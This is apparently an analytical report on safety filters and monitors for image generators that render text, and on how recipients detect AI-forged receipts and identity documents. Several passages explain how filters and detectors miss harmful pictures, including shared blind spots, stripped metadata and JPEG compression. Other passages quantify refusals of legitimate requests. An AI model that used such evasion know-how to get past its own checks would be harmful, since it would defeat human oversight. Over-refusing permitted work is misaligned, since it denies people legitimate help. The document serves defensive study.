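The definitions can also differ where OpenAI does have a rule. Zhu and colleagues told the language model writing their requests to put placeholders where dangerous details would go. The judges could still give a picture with these placeholders full marks for realised harm, since it contained everything the request asked for. OpenAI says it has moved towards judging the real risk of an output, so its grader might reasonably pass a weapon diagram with the crucial parts left blank.

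**They use different requests.** OpenAI wrote its requests to break rules in the categories it tracks. Zhu and colleagues looked for pictures that are harmful because of what they let someone do, many of which fall outside those categories. Even with one company, one policy and one set of safeguards, the choice of requests changes the result. In 2025, OpenAI tested its full stack on three sets:

| Requests | Forbidden output avoided | Permitted requests not refused |
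|---|---|---|
| From human red teamers | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically from the policies | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 93.2% | 99.3% |

The stack looked safest on the artificial attacks. On requests that resembled real use, it let through more than twice as much forbidden output and refused far fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but requests written as attacks may be easier to recognise.

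**They probably reach the generator by different routes.** Both outside teams refer to GPT Image 2 by its developer name and cite its developer page, which suggests that they used the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. A direct API request may skip the chat model, which in ChatGPT can refuse a request or make it safer. The effect of this difference is unclear because OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't compare the two routes. In 2025 the company listed refusals by the chat model as a safeguard in both.

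These differences probably don't explain everything. GPT Image 2 refused only about 36 of the 669 requests, and very likely more than 36 involve self-harm, violence, chemical weapons, hate or sexual exploitation, all of which OpenAI has rules about. Some forbidden pictures therefore probably got through as well, unless the placeholders made them harmless.

OpenAI could settle much of this by running its filters and its grader on the pictures from FVH-Bench. If the grader classifies them as safe, either the policy has a gap or the researchers' definition is too broad. If it classifies them as violations but the filters let them through, the filters need improvement. Zhu and colleagues have reported the problems they found to the companies concerned and plan to give approved researchers access to the sensitive material.

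### Whether two layers miss the same pictures

Two imperfect filters can work well together if they make different mistakes. If one has recall *a* and the other has recall *b*, and their failures are independent, then together they catch

1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

of the harmful pictures. For Images 2.0 in instant mode, the output filter missed 12.7% and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. Independent filters would both miss 12.7% × 22.8%, or 2.9%, for a combined recall of 97.1%. OpenAI observed 96.1%. In numbers of pictures, the formula predicts that both layers would miss 20 of the 685, and they missed 27.

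The layers were therefore nearly independent, though slightly more likely to fail on the same pictures. The prompt filter caught 78% of the pictures that the output filter caught and 69% of those it missed. In thinking mode, the predicted and observed rates were even closer, at 88.0% and 87.5%.

It makes sense that the failures were mostly unrelated, since one layer checks the request and the other checks the finished picture. An innocent description that produces a gory scene can get past the first layer but not the second. This works only because OpenAI built both layers to look for gore. Both layers miss a fake receipt for the same reason. The request mentions an ordinary shop, the picture shows an ordinary receipt, and neither layer has a rule that applies.

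Even a small blind spot shared by both layers can make their combined recall much lower than their separate figures suggest. Suppose 10% of the harmful pictures in a test belong to a new kind that neither layer can detect, while the overall recall of each layer stays at 87.3% and 77.2%. The layers must then catch 97.0% and 85.8% of the other pictures, and if they fail independently there, they catch 99.6% of them together. Their combined recall over the whole set is 99.6% of 90%, or 89.6%. A prediction from the two overall figures that assumed independence across the whole set would be 97.1%, so the actual miss rate would be 10.4% instead of the predicted 2.9%.

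In OpenAI's test, the layers together missed 3.9% of the violating pictures, so any shared blind spot was no larger than that. But the test contained only harms that OpenAI tracks, so a developer can't apply its result to forged certificates and has to test the combined layers on those separately. If each layer catches 2% of forged certificates, two layers together catch at most 4%, and the developer would do better to give one of the layers a rule it can apply to them.

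### How many examples a test needs

OpenAI's 2025 test of illicit instructions included 25 human-written examples, too few to rule out a failure rate of about 11% even if the system passed them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent examples is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 11.3% for 25 examples.

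The same calculation gives the limits for larger tests:

| Examples without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Adding new examples is more useful than running each one several times, because repeated attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

Splitting a large test into categories causes the same problem. The extremism row for Images 2.5 shows no unsafe pictures for either model, but its percentages are consistent with a set of 39 requests. With no failures in 39 requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.4%, which is higher than the rate measured for wrongdoing.

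Estimating recall takes even more requests, because recall is calculated only from those that produce a harmful picture. Of the 245 wrongdoing requests, about 32 would have given Sunburst's users an unsafe picture. The filters stopped 25 of these, which gives the 78% recall in the table. With so few pictures, the true recall could be between about 61% and 89%. To get 300 harmful pictures at the same rate, OpenAI would need about 2,300 wrongdoing requests.

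For forged documents the yield should be much higher, because current generators refuse few requests for them. At the earlier estimate of 15 cents a page, generating 300 forged certificates and 300 controls would cost $90. Labeling them would take 30 hours in total if three people each spent a minute on every image.

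## Adding safeguards that read and interpret text

Once a developer knows which harmful pictures its filters miss, it can close the gap in several ways. The easiest is to connect existing software, and one of the hardest is to retrain the generator. Some of these fixes catch most of the harmful pictures in tests. Few of the tests measured how many legitimate pictures the fixes would block, so their effect on users is less clear.

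### Extracting the words with OCR

An OCR pipeline extracts the words from a finished picture and passes them to a text classifier. If the classifier flags offensive words, the product could blur or overwrite only those words, as Kumar and colleagues describe, and leave the user with a usable street scene instead of an error message.

Misspelled slurs can get past the classifier. A developer could catch more of them by using edit distance, the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another. Kumar and colleagues use a version of it to score pictures. They cut the extracted text into short runs of words and keep the smallest distance between any run and the target word, so surrounding text doesn't hide a match. A filter could flag every run within one edit of a listed slur or obscenity. However, "duck" and "shirt" are each one letter away from a common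 obscenity, so the filter would need a second check before it blurred anything.

The loss of context, which hides the second meaning of "yellow fever", is harder to repair. OCR also loses the layout. It would extract the symptoms and the advice from the hospital handout with the misleading decision tree, but not the arrows between them, so the result might resemble an ordinary leaflet.

Zhu and colleagues found that pictures with better structure and layout tended to be more usable for harmful purposes. With the generator and the request held constant, the correlation between the two was 0.50 for pictures that enable harmful actions and 0.53 for simulated interfaces. A filter that reads only the words therefore misses much of what makes these pictures useful to a wrongdoer.

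### A monitor with a written policy

A safety reasoning monitor judges the picture and the words together, so it takes context into account. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the company's monitor checks both the generator's inputs and its outputs. In the launch text for its 2025 generator, which the website Diffus reposted, OpenAI said it had trained a reasoning model to work directly from human-written safety rules.

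This design makes it easier to cover a new harm, because the company can write a rule, as OpenAI did when it adapted its biology policy to images, instead of collecting thousands of labelled pictures to train another classifier. The company still needs labelled pictures to test the rule, and OpenAI says it has also improved its monitor with new training.

The wording of the rule matters. Zhu and colleagues gave several detectors a general policy that forbids, among other things, "deceptive use of fabricated identities, credentials, or authorizations". Under the policy, a document doesn't break the rules merely by looking official, and the detector must not invent an intent. These instructions protect harmless certificates, but the detector still has to decide what counts as evidence of deception.

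A rule for forged prescriptions should therefore be more specific. It could define a prescription as a picture that names a drug, a dose, a patient and a prescriber, and exempt any copy with "specimen" printed across those fields. It should also include borderline examples, such as a pharmacy textbook page, and specify how the monitor should handle uncertain cases.

### Breaking the judgement into conditions

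Zhu and colleagues got better results by asking narrower questions instead of the general question of whether a picture is harmful. Their method, condition-decomposed detection, has three conditions and a benign exception for each of the five harmful functions.

| Function | Relevant content | Harm | Support from the presentation | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action enablement | A behaviour or procedure a viewer could copy | It would help someone cause harm | Steps, choices or advice give usable help | The picture only warns against the behaviour or criticises it |
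| Evidence fabrication | A record or claim that could serve as evidence | Visible signs of fabrication, such as conflicting fields | The claim looks like usable proof | A clear specimen, fictional, invalid or training context |
| Interface simulation | An interface, conversation or notification | The interaction contains a deceptive or abusive mechanism | Messages and controls make it credible or usable | Ordinary activity, or a clearly marked warning or example |
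| Authority mimicry | An institution, expert or official notice | The claim is visibly misleading, dangerous or inconsistent | The authority makes the claim more credible | The picture refutes or satirises the claim |
| Persuasive packaging | Promotion of a behaviour, claim or product | The thing promoted is harmful or deceptive | The design helps to promote it | Ordinary advertising, neutral reporting or a counter-message |

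A single model call evaluates every condition and exception. The picture counts as unsafe if at least one function meets all three conditions and its exception doesn't apply. If the first call finds the picture safe, a second call searches for evidence the first missed, and a further call checks any proposal to flag the picture. If the picture still looks safe, the review runs once more.

GPT-5.4's recall rose from 62.6% with the general policy to 90.8% with detailed conditions. Recall for Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 49.8% to 80.4%, so the small model with detailed conditions did better than GPT-5.4 with the general policy. Neither model flagged any of the 200 harmless controls.

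The test probably overstates how well the method works, for two reasons. The general policy was applied once to each picture, while the new method used up to five calls, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of repeated checks. The conditions also follow the same five functions that the team used to write the test requests, so the method may be worse at catching harms that fit those functions badly, such as a slur on a wall in the background.

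The method would also need more calls per picture in a real product than the reported average of 1.57. Each picture that the system passes needs at least three calls, one for the first judgement and two for the reviews. In the test with GPT-5.4, the system passed 246 of the 700 pictures, so the average across all 700 should be at least 1.70, and the reported figure presumably leaves out some of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, the average would be about three because nearly every picture is harmless.

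At OpenAI's 4 billion pictures a week, this means about 12 billion calls. Three checks of two seconds each would also double the wait for a low-quality picture from OpenAI's faster model, which can take as little as six seconds. A developer could avoid most of these calls and the delay they add by using a lightweight text detector to send only pictures with a lot of writing to the full check. If the detector forwarded 95% of the harmful pictures and the full check caught 90.8% of those, together they would catch 86% of all harmful pictures.

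As with the older detectors, zero false alarms on 200 controls doesn't rule out 60 million wrongly blocked pictures a week. If one picture in 10,000 is harmful, the method would catch about 363,000 harmful ones each week, so more than 99% of its alarms could be false. For at least half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be below about one in 11,000. To show that, a developer would need to test about 33,000 varied controls without a false alarm.

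### Retraining the generator

Kumar and colleagues tried to stop Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) from writing offensive words by retraining its CLIP text encoders. For each offensive word in their training set, they used GPT-4 to find a similar but harmless one, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". They then put 337 offensive words and their replacements into 218 sentence templates, such as a request for a panda holding a sign.

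During training, a frozen copy of the encoder processed the harmless version of each request. The team adjusted the working encoder until it produced nearly the same numbers for the offensive version. If the training succeeds, a user who types "scumbag" gets a picture of a sign that says something like "stuff bag". The team tested the result on 100 offensive words that had not appeared in training.

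The measures of success give conflicting results. In the table below, a higher edit distance means the text in the picture differs more from the requested word. The F1 score combines the share of letters in the picture that belong to the requested word with the share of requested letters that appear in the picture, so a lower score means a larger change.

| Measure | Harmless text, before and after | Offensive text, before and after |
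|---|---|---|
| N-gram edit distance (closest run of words) | 1.70 → 2.45 | 1.00 → 3.05 |
| Edit distance (all text in the picture) | 2.30 → 6.95 | 1.40 → 5.96 |
| F1 score | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 |

After the retraining, the n-gram edit distance from the requested text rose more for offensive text (2.05) than for harmless text (0.75), as the team wanted. But F1 fell more for harmless text (30 points) than for offensive text (23.5 points).

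Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of replacement words. "Scumbag" and "stuff bag" share five letters, so a picture with a perfect replacement would still get an F1 score of about 67 if the score ignores letter order. A score of 69.1 for offensive text is therefore compatible with success. The choice of replacement words doesn't explain the damage to harmless text, where ordinary edit distance rose by 4.65 but n-gram distance rose by only 0.75. This difference suggests that much of the damage was extra lettering around the requested word, which would still be a defect for someone who wanted a clean shop sign.

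The published examples are also mixed. The retrained model misspelled "alley" on a harmless sign, and one highly offensive phrase remained easy to recognise. These results come from the 2025 preprint, in which some of the reported changes don't match the scores beside them. For example, it lists the fall in F1 for offensive text as 22.69 points, but the two scores differ by 23.49. The AAAI conference published the paper in 2026, and a developer should check that version before relying on the numbers.

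The method also has limited uses. The team had to leave out SD3's third encoder, T5, because it was another possible source of offensive text. The method doesn't transfer directly to Infinity, a generator with a newer design. It also can't prevent forged receipts, because they contain no offensive word to replace.

### Checking facts before drawing

EpiReal-Bench showed that generators often draw convincing evidence for claims they can identify as false. Ye and colleagues tried to close this gap by putting a short instruction before each request. It tells the generator to check the central claim against its own knowledge, draw the picture only if it is confident that the claim is accurate, and refuse if the claim is false, misleading or impossible to verify. The instruction exempts explicit fiction and satire.

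The table compares the share of requests that produced a fully convincing picture with and without the instruction, assuming the team used the same direct requests both times.

| Generator | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 77.0% | 23.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 55.8% | 7.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 89.4% | 64.3% |

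This is a large improvement for a paragraph of text, and no older filter in the study did as well on any of the four generators. But not all the remaining requests were refused. The team counts a request as intercepted if the picture scores below 5 out of 5, so some "intercepted" pictures may still be fairly convincing. Grok improved least. Its trouble recognising false claims can't fully explain this, because Seedream had recognised even fewer and improved more.

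Ye and colleagues didn't report how many true claims the instruction would block. When they asked the generators to judge true claims, accuracy ranged from 92.8% for Seedream to 99.1% for Nano Banana 2. A generator could refuse to draw more true claims than these figures suggest, because the instruction requires it to be confident in a claim and it can't confirm news from after its training.

Everyday documents are a bigger problem, because a model cannot verify that a particular bakery charges $4 for a loaf. A generator that followed the instruction literally would refuse to draw the bakery's price list. A developer should limit the check to public matters such as elections, disasters and medical advice, which would exempt all receipts, including fake ones.

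Ye and colleagues suggest that future systems check claims against reliable outside sources. This takes much more work than adding an instruction, but it would help with recent news. ChatGPT's thinking mode can already search the web. The exemption for fiction also needs work because it relies on users being honest. A developer could require a visible "fiction" label on the picture. Many novelists could accept that, but few makers of film props could.

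### The cost of refusing too much

All of these safeguards can block legitimate requests, which is usually their main drawback because most users are honest. The clearest figures come from OpenAI's 2025 tests, which compared the company's filters alone with the same filters plus the chat model's refusals.

| Test requests | Forbidden output avoided | Permitted requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
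| Human red teamers, all topics | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 91.4% → 95.2% | 91.7% → 79.5% |
| Erotic content | 97.1% → 97.9% | 91.2% → 88.4% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | 99.9% → 99.9% | 95.9% → 95.9% |
| Based on real-world use | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

Across all the red teamers' topics, the refusals improved the safety score by 1.6 points and lowered the score for permitted requests by 8.5. With equal numbers of forbidden and permitted requests, the refusals would be worthwhile only if one forbidden picture did more than five times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. If one request in 1,000 were forbidden and the same rates applied, a forbidden picture would have to do about 5,300 times as much harm.

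On requests based on real-world use, however, each score changed by only 0.3 points. Red teamers deliberately write requests close to the line between permitted and prohibited content, so their tests overstate how much refusals affect an ordinary user. The refusals do affect people whose legitimate work lies close to that line, such as a historian of war. With the refusals added, the system turned down about a fifth of the permitted requests in the category for violent, abusive or hateful imagery.

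OpenAI defends a permissive policy by citing creative freedom, and says it wants to support game development, historical exploration and education. It generally allows violence in artistic and fictional work, and hate symbols in critical or educational contexts. It also stopped trying to block every picture of a public figure, because a narrower rule leaves room for satire and political speech. In unclear cases involving violence and bullying, OpenAI said it would be more permissive than with DALL·E, take extra care with users who may be under 18, and learn from how people used the product.

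Ye and colleagues are more worried about the people who see the pictures. They argue that image generators make false claims look like evidence, and that as such pictures become easier to make, checking them becomes the hard part. On this view, OpenAI's trade-off between user freedom and safety overlooks the fact that the user gets the freedom while others, such as the reader of a fake newspaper page or the employer who pays a false claim, bear the risk without having agreed to it. Learning from real use also means that some people may be hurt before the rules change.

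Receipts are a hard case for both bans and condition-decomposed detection. A receipt used as a film prop has to look real on camera, so printing "specimen" across it would ruin it. If 99 of every 100 requests for receipts are innocent, a ban turns away 99 innocent people to stop one. Condition-decomposed detection avoids this mainly by also letting through fake receipts whose prices add up.

The best compromise is probably rules that inconvenience forgers more than honest users. Filmmakers can usually use an invented shop, while a forger will often want one their employer recognises. A developer could therefore allow receipts from invented shops and add a "specimen" mark to those that name real ones. The mark would still annoy some shopkeepers, but they could design their own receipts from a blank template. The chat model can refuse when the user mentions a false claim, and account enforcement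 can look for users who make dozens of receipts with different dates. A careful forger who wants one receipt from an unknown café will still get it, but that fraud is worth too little to justify blocking everyone else.

### What remains possible for open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can include filters, but users control the software and can remove them, so Kumar and colleagues looked for a safeguard inside the model.

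They also tested three older methods of this kind. AURA weakens the parts of a network that are most active when it produces toxic text. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder on matched pairs of unsafe and safe examples. Both changed harmless text almost as much as offensive text, as measured by n-gram edit distance. ESD, which trains the image model to avoid a chosen concept, looked more selective. But they could run it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could barely render legible text before the change, so the result is weak evidence about generators that render text well.

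Safeguards inside a model still work after someone downloads it, though a person who knows how to retrain the model can probably undo them. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so it has to finish testing before release. If the documents the model generates in testing are too realistic, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own service. Websites that run open-weight models for their visitors can also add filters outside the model, because the visitors don't control the software.

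None of these safeguards stops someone from forging receipts on their own computer. The developer can't remove a model's ability to write false receipts without also removing its ability to write ordinary ones, so the people who receive these forgeries have to guard against them.

### Matching safeguards to gaps

For each gap, the table lists the cheapest safeguard likely to close most of it. No safeguard tested so far is adequate for receipts, so that row gives the best available option.

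| Gap | Example | Cheapest adequate safeguard | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter checks typed text but not pictures | A page of shoplifting instructions | OCR and the existing text filter | Misses meaning that depends on the layout |
| A policy exists, but no filter detects the written word | A slur on a wall | OCR that tolerates misspellings, with a monitor to check doubtful cases | False alarms on similar words |
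| No policy names the harm, and few people have an innocent use for the picture | A filled-in prescription | A specific written policy for the existing monitor, with an exemption for marked specimens | Needs test pictures close to the line |
| No policy names the harm, and most uses are innocent | A shop receipt | Narrow rules on real businesses and stated purposes, plus account enforcement | Misses a careful forger |
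| A policy exists, but the monitor misses how the picture causes harm | A misleading medical decision tree | Condition-decomposed detection on text-heavy pictures | About three model calls for each harmless picture checked |
| The generator draws public claims it knows are false | A fake newspaper page | An instruction to check facts first, limited to public matters | Refuses some true claims, especially recent news |
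| Users can remove the outside filters | Slurs from an open-weight model | Retraining the text encoder before release, if the model has a suitable one | Damages harmless text |

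## Forged documents in use, and how recipients can check them

Even a well-filtered generator will sometimes make a fake receipt for a careful forger, and then only the recipient can stop the fraud. Since 2025, employees have submitted enough AI-generated receipts that expense-software companies have published figures on them. There is less evidence about other forged documents, though some of the evidence on identity documents is reassuring.

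### Fake receipts in expense claims

People began sharing fake receipts soon after OpenAI released its new image generator in March 2025. Axios's *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool*, published on 3 April 2025, mentioned viral examples of receipts and forged cease-and-desist letters, which were demonstrations rather than frauds. In Axios's own tests, the generator made plausible receipts, job offers and adverts for Bitcoin investments.

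Evidence of actual fraud comes mainly from AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims. In March 2025, none of the fake documents it flagged were AI-generated. By September, about 14% were, according to *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025) from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. By mid-May 2026, the share had reached 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026).

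That headline overstates the finding, because AppZen counted only fake documents that its software flagged. Expense fraud also includes claiming personal purchases with genuine receipts, which more than a quarter of US employees admitted to in a survey described in the same PYMNTS article.

A rising share of AI-generated receipts among the fakes caught doesn't prove that fraud has increased. If a company used to catch 100 receipts made from templates and now catches 29 of those and 71 AI-generated ones, the forgers have only changed tools. If it still catches 100 template receipts and also 242 AI-generated ones, the AI share is the same but the number of fakes caught has more than tripled. AppZen's published figures fit both cases. Its software may also have become better at recognising AI images, which would raise the share without any change in what employees do.

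The sums are small so far. Over 14 months, AppZen caught 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The claims totaled $148,143, or about $850 per company. AppZen's chief technology officer says fake receipts are still an "extremely small percentage" of all those submitted, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50 each, and the largest total for a single person was $12,900.

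AI-generated fakes were for about $100 on average, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. This fits the earlier calculation, in which cheaper forgery mattered most for small, repeatable claims. AppZen's explanation is that employees keep the amounts low enough for automatic approval. Both explanations may be right.

In a survey published in June 2026 by Emburse, which sells expense-management software, 40% of US employees said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt. Of all respondents, 19% said they had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated a real one and 6% had recreated a lost receipt. The last group may only have been claiming money they were owed.

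Emburse's figure is hard to reconcile with AppZen's. AppZen caught an average of four employees at each of the 174 companies, at least one of which is among the ten largest in the United States. Emburse's figure would mean 400 employees at a company where 1,000 people file expenses. Either AppZen's software misses nearly everyone who does this, or the survey greatly overstates how common it is.

Expense fraud was already common before image generators could produce a usable receipt. University of Technology Sydney's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted to it and another 15% were considering it. The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much AI has added.

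| Figure | Who produced it | What the producer sells | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.8% of flagged fakes were AI-generated, May 2026 | AppZen | Software that detects false claims | Whether total fraud rose |
| 40% of US employees had generated a fake receipt, June 2026 | Emburse, using the polling firm Atomik Research | Expense-management software | How many claims were fraudulent, and for how much |
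| Over $1 million in fraudulent invoices flagged in 90 days, 2025 | Ramp | Finance software that flags suspicious invoices | How many of the invoices were AI-generated |

All three companies benefit if employers worry about fake receipts. Their figures may still be accurate, but no independent body has produced a comparable count to check them against.

Responding to the first reports in spring 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechRadar that the company monitors image generations, uses internal tools to verify which images its products made, and would "take action when we identify violations of our usage policies", as quoted by Okemwa in *ChatGPT's new image generator is insanely good at faking receipts*. The spokesperson added that every image carried metadata identifying it as AI-generated. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* objected that anyone can export an image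 without its metadata in one click. An approver who received such a copy had no access to OpenAI's internal tools, so these measures offered little help in spotting the fraud.

AppZen can count fake receipts because its customers' claims pass through its software, and Emburse surveyed employees about them. Neither company's figures cover forged prescriptions, doctored photos in refund claims or false payment screenshots. Many of these go to a single pharmacist or seller, who may never learn that the picture was fake and has no reason to record how it was made. The prediction about receipts has come true, but there are no comparable figures to test the others.

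### Why identity documents are harder to forge

Identity documents have physical security features that receipts lack. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested whether publicly available generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana Pro, could imitate these features. The tasks were creating documents from scratch, placing a clean template in a realistic scene as if someone had photographed it on a table, replacing the portrait, and adding text.

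The generated cards had convincing layouts and colours, but close inspection showed that the models had smoothed out fine security patterns and distorted the tiny lettering. The portraits lacked the texture of laser engraving or the irregular dots of inkjet printing. When told to change only the portrait, the models often altered the rest of the card too.

Vinogradov saw a lot of unreadable text, but this finding will probably become outdated sooner than others because the study came out in January 2026, three months before GPT Image 2. Better spelling won't by itself enable a model to reproduce a hologram or the grain of an engraved portrait. The evidence is also qualitative. Vinogradov chose the examples, knew when inspecting them that a model had made them, and did not submit any to a working verification system.

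Fabricated evidence scored low on usability in the test by Zhu and colleagues, but this is less reassuring because many of those records may contradict themselves.

Vinogradov cites media reports from 2024 that customers of OnlyFake, an underground service, had used its forged identity documents to pass checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and at companies such as PayPal and Revolut. OnlyFake advertised "neural networks", but Vinogradov thinks it relied mainly on templates, with AI perhaps adding portraits and signatures. A similar service, VerifTools, left traces of ordinary image-editing software in its files. These cases are stronger evidence that some checks are weak than that image generators are good at forging identity cards.

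How easily a generated picture can pass depends on what the recipient checks.

| Check | What a forgery must get right | Prospects for a generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk glances at a photo | Layout, portrait and readable text | Good |
| Software reads the text and compares the fields | Correct and consistent details | Improving with text rendering |
| An expert examines a sharp image | Printing texture, tiny lettering and security patterns | Poor in Vinogradov's tests |
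| A reader checks the chip | A valid digital signature from the issuing authority | None, because a picture has no chip |

The chip in a modern passport stores the holder's details and photo, along with a digital signature that a passport reader can verify. Improved text rendering doesn't help a forger produce that signature, but it does help them pass remote checks that require only a photo of the document. These checks are weaker when the photo is poor, because blur, low resolution and compression hide the flaws that Vinogradov found. A company that accepts a dim phone picture therefore gives up much of the protection built into the document.

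Vinogradov reports that in September 2025 Singapore's financial regulator encouraged banks to check holograms, tiny print and inks that change colour. A short video of the customer tilting the card shows whether the hologram changes as it should, which a still image can't show. The regulator also recommended comparing the details with trusted records.

### Looking for a provenance mark

A paper receipt has no chip or hologram, but an AI-generated image of a receipt may carry a provenance mark, which records that AI made it. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata, which is attached to the file in an industry-standard format, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is embedded in the image.

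Metadata can carry more detail than a watermark. Schneier's *Faking Receipts with AI* quotes a Financial Times report that expense software looks for this metadata, but that taking a photo or screenshot of the image removes it. A screenshot creates a new file but copies the pixels, so a watermark can survive it. OpenAI says it now puts both marks on images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API.

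OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* introduced a public tool that recipients can use to look for the marks in images, audio files and PDFs. In July 2026 OpenAI added an API, so an expense system can check every receipt without a person uploading each file.

A positive result is useful but does not prove fraud. OpenAI says the tool looks for signs that its products processed a file, not only that they generated it. A photo of a genuine receipt might therefore be marked if an employee asked ChatGPT to straighten it. The approver should ask for the original before accusing anyone.

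A negative result means much less because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out, the measures cover only OpenAI's own products. A forger can use an open-weight model that adds no mark, or an old-fashioned template. The tool also can't find a mark that someone has removed or damaged. OpenAI acknowledges in the card for Images 2.5 that there is "no single solution to provenance".

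### Detecting AI images without a mark

Other software tries to recognise AI-generated images from the picture alone. Many of these detectors look for faint pixel patterns that generators leave behind. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 can also judge whether a picture looks real.

*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three general models on 20,000 text-heavy pictures in 28 languages, half of them real and half AI-generated. About 80% were screenshots, and the rest were photos or scans of paper. The team matched the topics and types of real and fake pictures, removed the metadata and saved every file in the same format, so that detectors couldn't succeed by spotting an irrelevant difference.

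No detector exceeded 80% accuracy on a test where random guessing would score 50%. The best, GAPL, detected 76.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the real pictures as fake. Most of the others labelled nearly every picture as real. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the real pictures but detected 37.8% of the fakes.

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways detectors fail, the first being that dense text overwhelms them. One detector, Gram-Net, scored 88.6% on pictures with the least text but 45.2% on pictures with a moderate amount. This comparison may be misleading, because each group mixes real and fake pictures, and a detector that labels nearly everything real does well on any group that is mostly real. If 90% of the low-text group and 41% of the middle group were real, six of the nine detectors listed would score within 1.5 points of their published figures even if text density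 had no effect on them.

Comparing only fakes from GPT Image 2 avoids this problem. GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% of those showing natural scenes without text, but only 37.8% of those full of text. GAPL's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 76.2%. Text-heavy fakes are therefore harder to detect, whether or not each extra line of text adds to the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues think the sharp edges of the letters hide the pixel patterns that many detectors rely on.

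Better text rendering also appears to make fakes harder to detect. The team used OCR to measure the share of important details from each request, such as names, amounts and drug doses, that appeared correctly in the picture. It was 41.8% for Qwen-Image-2 and 70.0% for GPT Image 2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% at telling Qwen-Image-2's pictures from real ones, but 77.9% on GPT Image 2's. Five of the six detectors in this comparison did worst on GPT Image 2. But with only four generators, the team can't separate the effect of rendering from other differences between the generators. For example, Seedream rendered details better than Nano Banana 2, yet all three general models were better at detecting Seedream's pictures.

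Ordinary handling of a file can make a detector useless, which is the most serious problem for expense checks. JPEG compression, which many phones and websites apply to photos, cut the accuracy of the detector GAPL from 79.3% to 57.1%. The wavy patterns that appear when someone photographs a screen cut it to 49.9%, no better than guessing. Another detector, DFFreq, labelled every compressed picture real and nearly every picture with added random noise fake. A forger who knows nothing about detectors may evade one just by sending a picture through an app that compresses it.

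### Results by type of document

An average detection score for all text-heavy pictures can hide large differences between types of document, such as receipts and spreadsheets. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six types using 6,109 pictures from GPT Image 2 and 5,986 real ones. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model that the team asked to label each picture real or AI-generated. The false positive rates were calculated from the published counts.

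| Type of picture | Fakes caught | Real pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 84.7% | 3.7% |
| Commercial posters | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Infographic charts | 63.4% | 8.7% |
| App screenshots | 61.4% | 0.5% |
| Academic posters | 59.5% | 5.5% |
| Tables | 6.9% | 11.1% |

Qwen did best on receipts, but on tables it flagged real pictures more often than fakes. The receipt result may be too favourable because the real receipts were scans from a 2019 research collection, so Qwen could have responded partly to differences between old scans and new generated pictures. Expense departments today also receive phone photos and PDFs.

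NPR, the best specialised detector in the study, caught 81.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the real pictures, but it caught almost none of the fake tables. When Wang and colleagues compressed the pictures as JPEGs, NPR missed nearly all the fakes of all six types.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, NPR caught only 24.7% of the fakes, even though GPT Image 2 apparently made those too. File formats may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues stored the generated images as PNGs, while some of the real ones were JPEGs, so the lack of compression may have helped NPR. Zhang and colleagues saved everything as lightly compressed JPEGs. Their lower figure is probably closer to what an employer would see, since people often submit compressed photos.

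Neither test covers someone who changes only the total on a genuine receipt. *TextShield-R1* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to distinguish real pictures, wholly generated ones and ones with local edits, and to locate the altered text. A marked total is more useful to an approver than a general warning because it shows which number to verify. Qu and colleagues also note that privacy rules keep many identity cards and contracts from leaving the organisation that holds them, so a recipient may not be able to have an outside model check them.

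### Why most flagged receipts are genuine

Even a detector that works as well as GAPL did on clean files would work poorly on expense claims, because most receipts are genuine. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 receipts, 1 in 200 of them forged, and checks them with a detector that has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate. The detector's rates are round figures close to GAPL's results, and the forgery rate is an assumption.

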